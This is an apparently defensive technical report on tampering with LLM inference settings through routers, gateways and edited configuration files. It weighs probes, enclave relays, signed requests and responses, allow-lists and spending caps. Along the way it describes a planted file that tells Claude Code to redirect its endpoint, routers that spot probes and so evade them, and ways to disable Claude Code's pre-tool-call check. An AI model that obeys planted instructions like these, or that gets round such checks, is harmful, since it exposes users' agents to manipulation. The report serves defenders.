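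Some verification methods can't detect a changed temperature because they compare internal values that the model computes before the software applies the temperature. In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, one such method needed only a few tokens to identify a heavily compressed model, but with false alarms kept below 1%, it was no better than guessing at detecting a temperature of 1.1.

Replaying responses requires the model's weights, so customers can't do it for Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra. At temperatures above zero, it also requires a seed that the server applies in a known way. At temperature zero there is no random noise, so the checker only has to confirm that the server chose the highest-scoring token each time.

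Karvonen and colleagues compared five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with a reference, using about 500,000 tokens from each host. Three hosts diverged noticeably. An older prompt template probably explained much of the difference for two of them, so a failed check is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering.

### Why selective tampering defeats probes

All these tests rely on the requests a customer checks being treated the same as the rest. This is a reasonable assumption for a misconfigured server, which consistently applies the same wrong setting. But an attacker can choose which requests to change, and two of the routers in Liu and colleagues' study already attacked only when triggered.

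Tampering is much harder to detect when a router alters only some requests, even if it picks them at random. If it raised the temperature from 1 to 1.7 in one request in ten, the weaker option would appear in 5.7% of responses instead of 4.7%. Detecting that would take about 3,050 probes, compared with 43 if every request were altered, because the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the share of requests altered.

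If a router can recognize probes, it could leave their settings unchanged, and sending more probes would not help. Probes are often easy to recognize because they may repeat one short question or include no tools, whereas a real coding session has a long history and changes at every step. A router could wait until the twentieth step of a session before lowering the reasoning effort. Karvonen and colleagues warn that checks at temperature zero have a similar weakness, since a dishonest provider could behave correctly at that temperature and cheat at all others.

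Customers can make probes harder for an intermediary to recognize by copying prompts from their own recent work and sending them at ordinary times with the usual tools and settings. Checking real responses after they arrive is better, because the intermediary has to decide whether to tamper before anyone has chosen which responses to check. If it altered 1% of responses, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered response.

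An altered response in the sample could still go unnoticed. A small change may become visible only over thousands of tokens, and the 299 unaltered responses would dilute the evidence. The attacker could also tamper with only a few valuable requests, such as those in which a second model decides whether to release new code.

With closed models, only the provider has the weights needed to replay a response. But if a router changed the temperature from 0.2 to 1.7, the provider would replay the response at 1.7 and find nothing wrong. To detect the tampering, the provider would also need to know that the developer had asked for 0.2.

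## What prevents or limits the attack

Signed messages could show a provider which temperature the developer asked for, but the major providers don't offer them yet. Companies mostly have to prevent changes in other ways or limit the harm they can do.

### Direct connections and sealed routers

When an agent connects directly to its model provider, no router can change its settings, but the company gives up the router's conveniences. Routers are especially common where direct access is restricted or expensive, according to Blake Crosley, so some customers can't easily do without one.

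A direct connection also depends on the address in the agent's configuration. Forever Security's planted file contained instructions for Claude Code to change that address. A firewall that lets the agent reach only approved addresses would block the redirected requests. HiddenLayer recommends limiting coding agents' outbound network access in general.

Customers who need a router could use one whose operator can't read or edit their requests. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes such a router, AEGIS, which handles requests inside an enclave, a region of a computer that the computer's operator can't inspect. A small program on the customer's machine gets signed proof from the enclave of the code it is running, and sends the request only if that code matches a version the customer has approved. The enclave then forwards the request body to the provider byte for byte. The operator still chooses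 the provider account and handles billing, but sees only encrypted traffic.

AEGIS runs the relay inside an enclave, so a temperature of 0.2 would reach the provider as 0.2. It was tested against rewritten tool calls and stolen secrets rather than changed settings, but the tests also confirmed that unusual request bodies arrived unaltered. AEGIS needs no help from the provider. For small requests, the enclave added about 2 milliseconds compared with running the same relay unprotected.

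The enclave doesn't translate between formats, so the agent has to write requests in each provider's own format. The customer must also trust the hardware and a review of 851 lines of code. To test how well coding agents could do that review, the researchers planted ten faults. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. One of the two Codex missed let the operator control the model named in the request body, and a similar fault could let an operator control the temperature.

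### Settings fixed on the server

A web application that forwards its users' inference settings can prevent this tampering on its own server. The server should build a new request, copy only the user's text into it and add its own settings. If a user sends a temperature of 1.7, it then has no effect on the model. This has almost no drawback unless the application is meant to let users choose settings.

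If users are allowed to change a setting, the server can enforce a range. In the two-option example, capping the temperature at 0.7 would limit the weaker option's chance to at most 1.4%, whatever value the user sent. A cap doesn't stop one user from changing another's setting within the range, so the application also has to check who may edit a shared value.

The server should list the fields it accepts and drop everything else. LiteLLM listed forbidden fields instead, which led to a flaw that let any logged-in user make the gateway send out its provider keys. According to Blake Crosley, the list omitted some sensitive fields and did not cover fields nested inside others. In a related flaw, LiteLLM blocked a custom address in two fields but accepted it inside a third. Both flaws involved addresses, but a list of forbidden inference settings would likewise omit any new setting a provider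 added until someone updated the list.

A provider that stops accepting a setting protects far more people, because its servers receive every request, whether a router, a file or a user set the temperature to 1.7. If the servers ignore the value, the attack has no effect. If they return an error, the attacker can only make requests fail, which a router could already do by not forwarding them. Limiting the setting to a range works the same way for values outside that range.

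If a model doesn't accept the temperature setting, users can no longer lower it to get more consistent answers or raise it to get more varied suggestions. They also can't follow MITRE's advice to find the best temperature by testing. Safety can suffer too, because a company can't fix a checking model's temperature at 0. It could take the majority of several verdicts instead, but 11 verdicts cost about 11 times as much as one.

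Providers can't remove the token limit or the effort setting as easily, because customers use them to control costs. A change at one provider also doesn't protect people who use open-weight models on other hosts.

### Configuration files and gateway rights

The easiest protection against altered defaults is to send every setting explicitly, since LiteLLM and vLLM use a default temperature only when a request doesn't specify one. This doesn't help with vLLM's token limit, which overrides higher values in requests.

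To protect the files, a company can review each change and store a hash of the approved version. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing 0.2 to 1.7 in the file produces a different one. The program that starts the agent recomputes the hash and stops if it doesn't match the approved one. The company has to keep the approved hash where the agent and its user can't edit it, or an attacker could replace both the file and its hash.

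Companies can limit the attack by approving specific versions of an agent's settings file, a skill or a downloaded model's default file, rather than always accepting the latest one. HiddenLayer recommends this approach and warns that a skill's metadata can hide changes to the model's configuration in a part that users and marketplaces rarely review.

Hashing causes false alarms when an agent saves legitimate changes to its own file, such as a newly approved command. Keeping the inference settings in a separate read-only file avoids most of these alarms. Hashing can't detect a change made in transit or a bad value that the reviewer missed before the file was hashed.

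A company gateway should separate permission to use a model from permission to change its settings, and few people should have the second. This would stop most employees from changing other people's requests. It would also slow developers down, since they would have to ask before trying a different temperature. If the company also keeps a copy of the approved settings outside the gateway, it can reload them after a break-in to undo any changes the intruder made to the defaults.

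Administrators can still change anything, and flaws in the gateway can allow its permissions to be bypassed. Two of the eleven LiteLLM advisories that Blake Crosley reviewed describe authentication flaws in releases before 1.84.0.

### Signing the request and the response

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If someone edits the signed data, the check fails.

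An agent could sign its whole request so that the provider could refuse any request altered in transit. HTTP Message Signatures, an existing internet standard, can already cover a message's body (Flores, 2026, *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*). But a commercial router sends requests under its own account, so it could discard the customer's signature and submit the altered request as its own. Signed requests are therefore better suited to a company gateway that uses the company's own provider account, because the provider can require a signature on everything sent from that account.

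A signed response can protect a router's customers too, but it has to cover more than the text. Suppose the provider signs only the text of its response:

1. The agent sends a request with a temperature of 0.2.
2. The router changes the temperature to 1.7 and forwards the request.
3. The provider runs the model at 1.7 and signs the text it produces.
4. The router passes on the text and the signature unchanged.
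5. The agent checks the signature and finds it valid.

The check succeeds because the provider did produce that text and the signed data doesn't include the temperature. Flores describes the same problem with an altered prompt, where the customer receives a genuine answer to a request they never made.

For the agent to detect the change, the provider must also sign something about the request it received. In Flores's design, this is a hash of the request body, which the agent compares with a hash of the request it sent. If the router changed the request, the hashes differ. The router can't forge a matching signature without the provider's private key. It could remove the signature, so Flores has providers announce publicly whether they sign every response. If a provider has said it does, a missing signature counts as a failure.

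A hash shows that the request changed but not how. A gateway that adds a harmless tracking number causes the same mismatch as an attacker who raises the temperature. Flores therefore requires the customer's software to report a mismatch but not to reject the response.

*AEX* suits inference settings better. The client chooses which fields the signature covers, so it could select temperature, top-p, the token limit and effort, and a tracking number would no longer matter. The signature also covers which of those fields the client left out. If the agent sends no temperature and a router adds 1.7, the client finds a mismatch. A trusted gateway that changes a setting can attach a signed receipt, so the customer can tell an authorized change from tampering.

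The provider could instead sign the complete response, including fields for the settings it used. The developer would then see the value 1.7, which would make the cause easier to find.

None of these signatures proves that the model ran at the stated temperature, because a dishonest host can sign a false statement. The customer would at least have lasting evidence of the host's claim to compare with a replay test. Signatures also can't reveal that an attacker edited the configuration file, because the agent then sends the attacker's value in its own request.

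### Proposals and adoption

Several designs for signed responses appeared in 2026. Flores's design is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, an internet standards body. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026) is another. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes receipts for models that run on confidential hardware. *llm_sign*, an open-source tool, signs each request and response with the private key that the provider already uses for TLS. Liu and colleagues proposed signed responses as the remedy for the attacks in their router study.

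At least one provider already signs every response. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* explains how customers of its EigenAI service can check the signatures, but the signed data doesn't include the temperature.

| Design | What the signature covers | Would it reveal a change from 0.2 to 1.7? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Model, tool name, tool arguments, stop reason and a random number from the client | No |
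| EigenLabs | Network, model, prompt and output | No |
| Tsyrulnikov | Model and hashes of the input and output | Only if the input includes the settings |
| *AI Attestation Receipts* | Several fields, including a hash of the request body | Yes, if the client compares hashes |
| Flores | Response, model, time and a hash of the request body | Yes, if the client kept its request or a hash of it |
| *AEX* | Response and the request fields the client chose | Yes, if the client chose temperature |
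| *llm_sign* | Request and response | Yes, if the client compares the signed request with its own |

Developers could easily miss the comparison in the last row, because the sample code for *llm_sign* passes only the response to the checking function. A developer who copied it would apparently have to add the comparison. The optional vLLM integration described for the tool covers only responses that arrive in one piece, while coding agents often receive theirs as a stream. Flores's draft covers streaming, but its two sample formats sign only the ordinary text and leave out tool calls, so a router could still rewrite a command.

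The largest providers have not adopted any of these designs, and coding assistants do not sign their requests either, according to Airia's *your ai gateway is a skeleton key*. In August 2026, Flores knew of no provider that signed its responses, so EigenLabs' signatures may be newer than that or little known.

meawoppl (2026), in *Sign Your Outputs*, attributes this to money. A signed answer is worth more because the customer can show it to others, but the lab earns money from it only once and may even sell fewer calls. This argument seems weak for agents, whose tool calls depend on the files and earlier steps of one particular job and are of little use to anyone else.

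Speed is not a serious obstacle either. In the *AEX* prototype, verifying a simple response took about half a millisecond, although the test ran on one computer with a simulated provider. Coordination is probably harder, because signatures protect nobody until providers create them, routers pass them on and clients check them. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* therefore recommends introducing protections in stages that each immediately benefit those who adopt them.

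### Limiting the harm

Restricting an agent's actions helps regardless of what caused the bad output. In Muzsai and colleagues' tests, agents at high temperatures deleted essential programs. Requiring a person to approve deletions would stop both these commands and ones forged by a router. However, approvals slow the work down, and Liu and colleagues' decoy study showed that many developers turn them off.

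An allow-list of commands, web addresses and software packages interrupts people less often. The policy gate in the router study used such lists, and informed attackers always got past it, for instance by hosting malicious code at an allowed address. Someone who only raises the temperature can't choose the agent's commands, so the gate should work better against parameter tampering, though nobody seems to have tested this. The gate can't stop an agent from doing a permitted task badly, such as writing a faulty fix into the right file.

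Claude Code can run a check like this before each tool call. Blake Crosley warns that a check that crashes doesn't block the call, and that a mistyped path in the settings file silently disables it. An attacker who can edit that file could therefore lower the effort setting and turn off the check at the same time.

To guard against invented package names, MITRE recommends independently verifying that a package exists, is not obsolete and comes from a trusted party. Checking only that it exists would not be enough, because the attacker publishes a real package under the invented name.

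Spending caps limit the cost of raised effort. At the prices Sun and colleagues measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, a company running 1,000 software engineering tasks a day at low effort would pay about $270. If an attacker raised the effort to extra high, at $1.24 a task, a daily cap of $400 would limit the extra spending to $130, but the company would reach the cap after about 320 of its 1,000 tasks. A cap set in the company's provider account is safer than one set in the gateway, because an attacker who controlled the gateway could raise its cap. Caps don't help against lowered effort, which reduces spending, but monitoring for unusually high or low usage might reveal it.

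Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* points out that the router study's three defenses can't verify whether a tool call matches what the model produced. Even a defense that could verify this would miss a changed temperature, because the call would still match the model's output.

The study's anomaly screening might catch some of the effects. It scores each tool call on features such as risky shell patterns and how random the arguments look, and a high temperature could make arguments look more random. But it also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, so a job with 30 harmless tool calls would trigger about two false alarms.

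The study's transparency log uses only about 1.26 KB per entry. It would be more useful against parameter tampering if providers signed a hash of each request, because the developer could then check any past request against the log.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested using a second model to review tool calls. Results varied widely among the four reviewer models, and neither model review nor an allow-list protected robustly against a malicious router. The reviewers ran through official endpoints that bypassed the router. A company that needs a router for its main model can likewise connect its reviewer directly to the provider, so the router can't change the reviewer's temperature or token limit.
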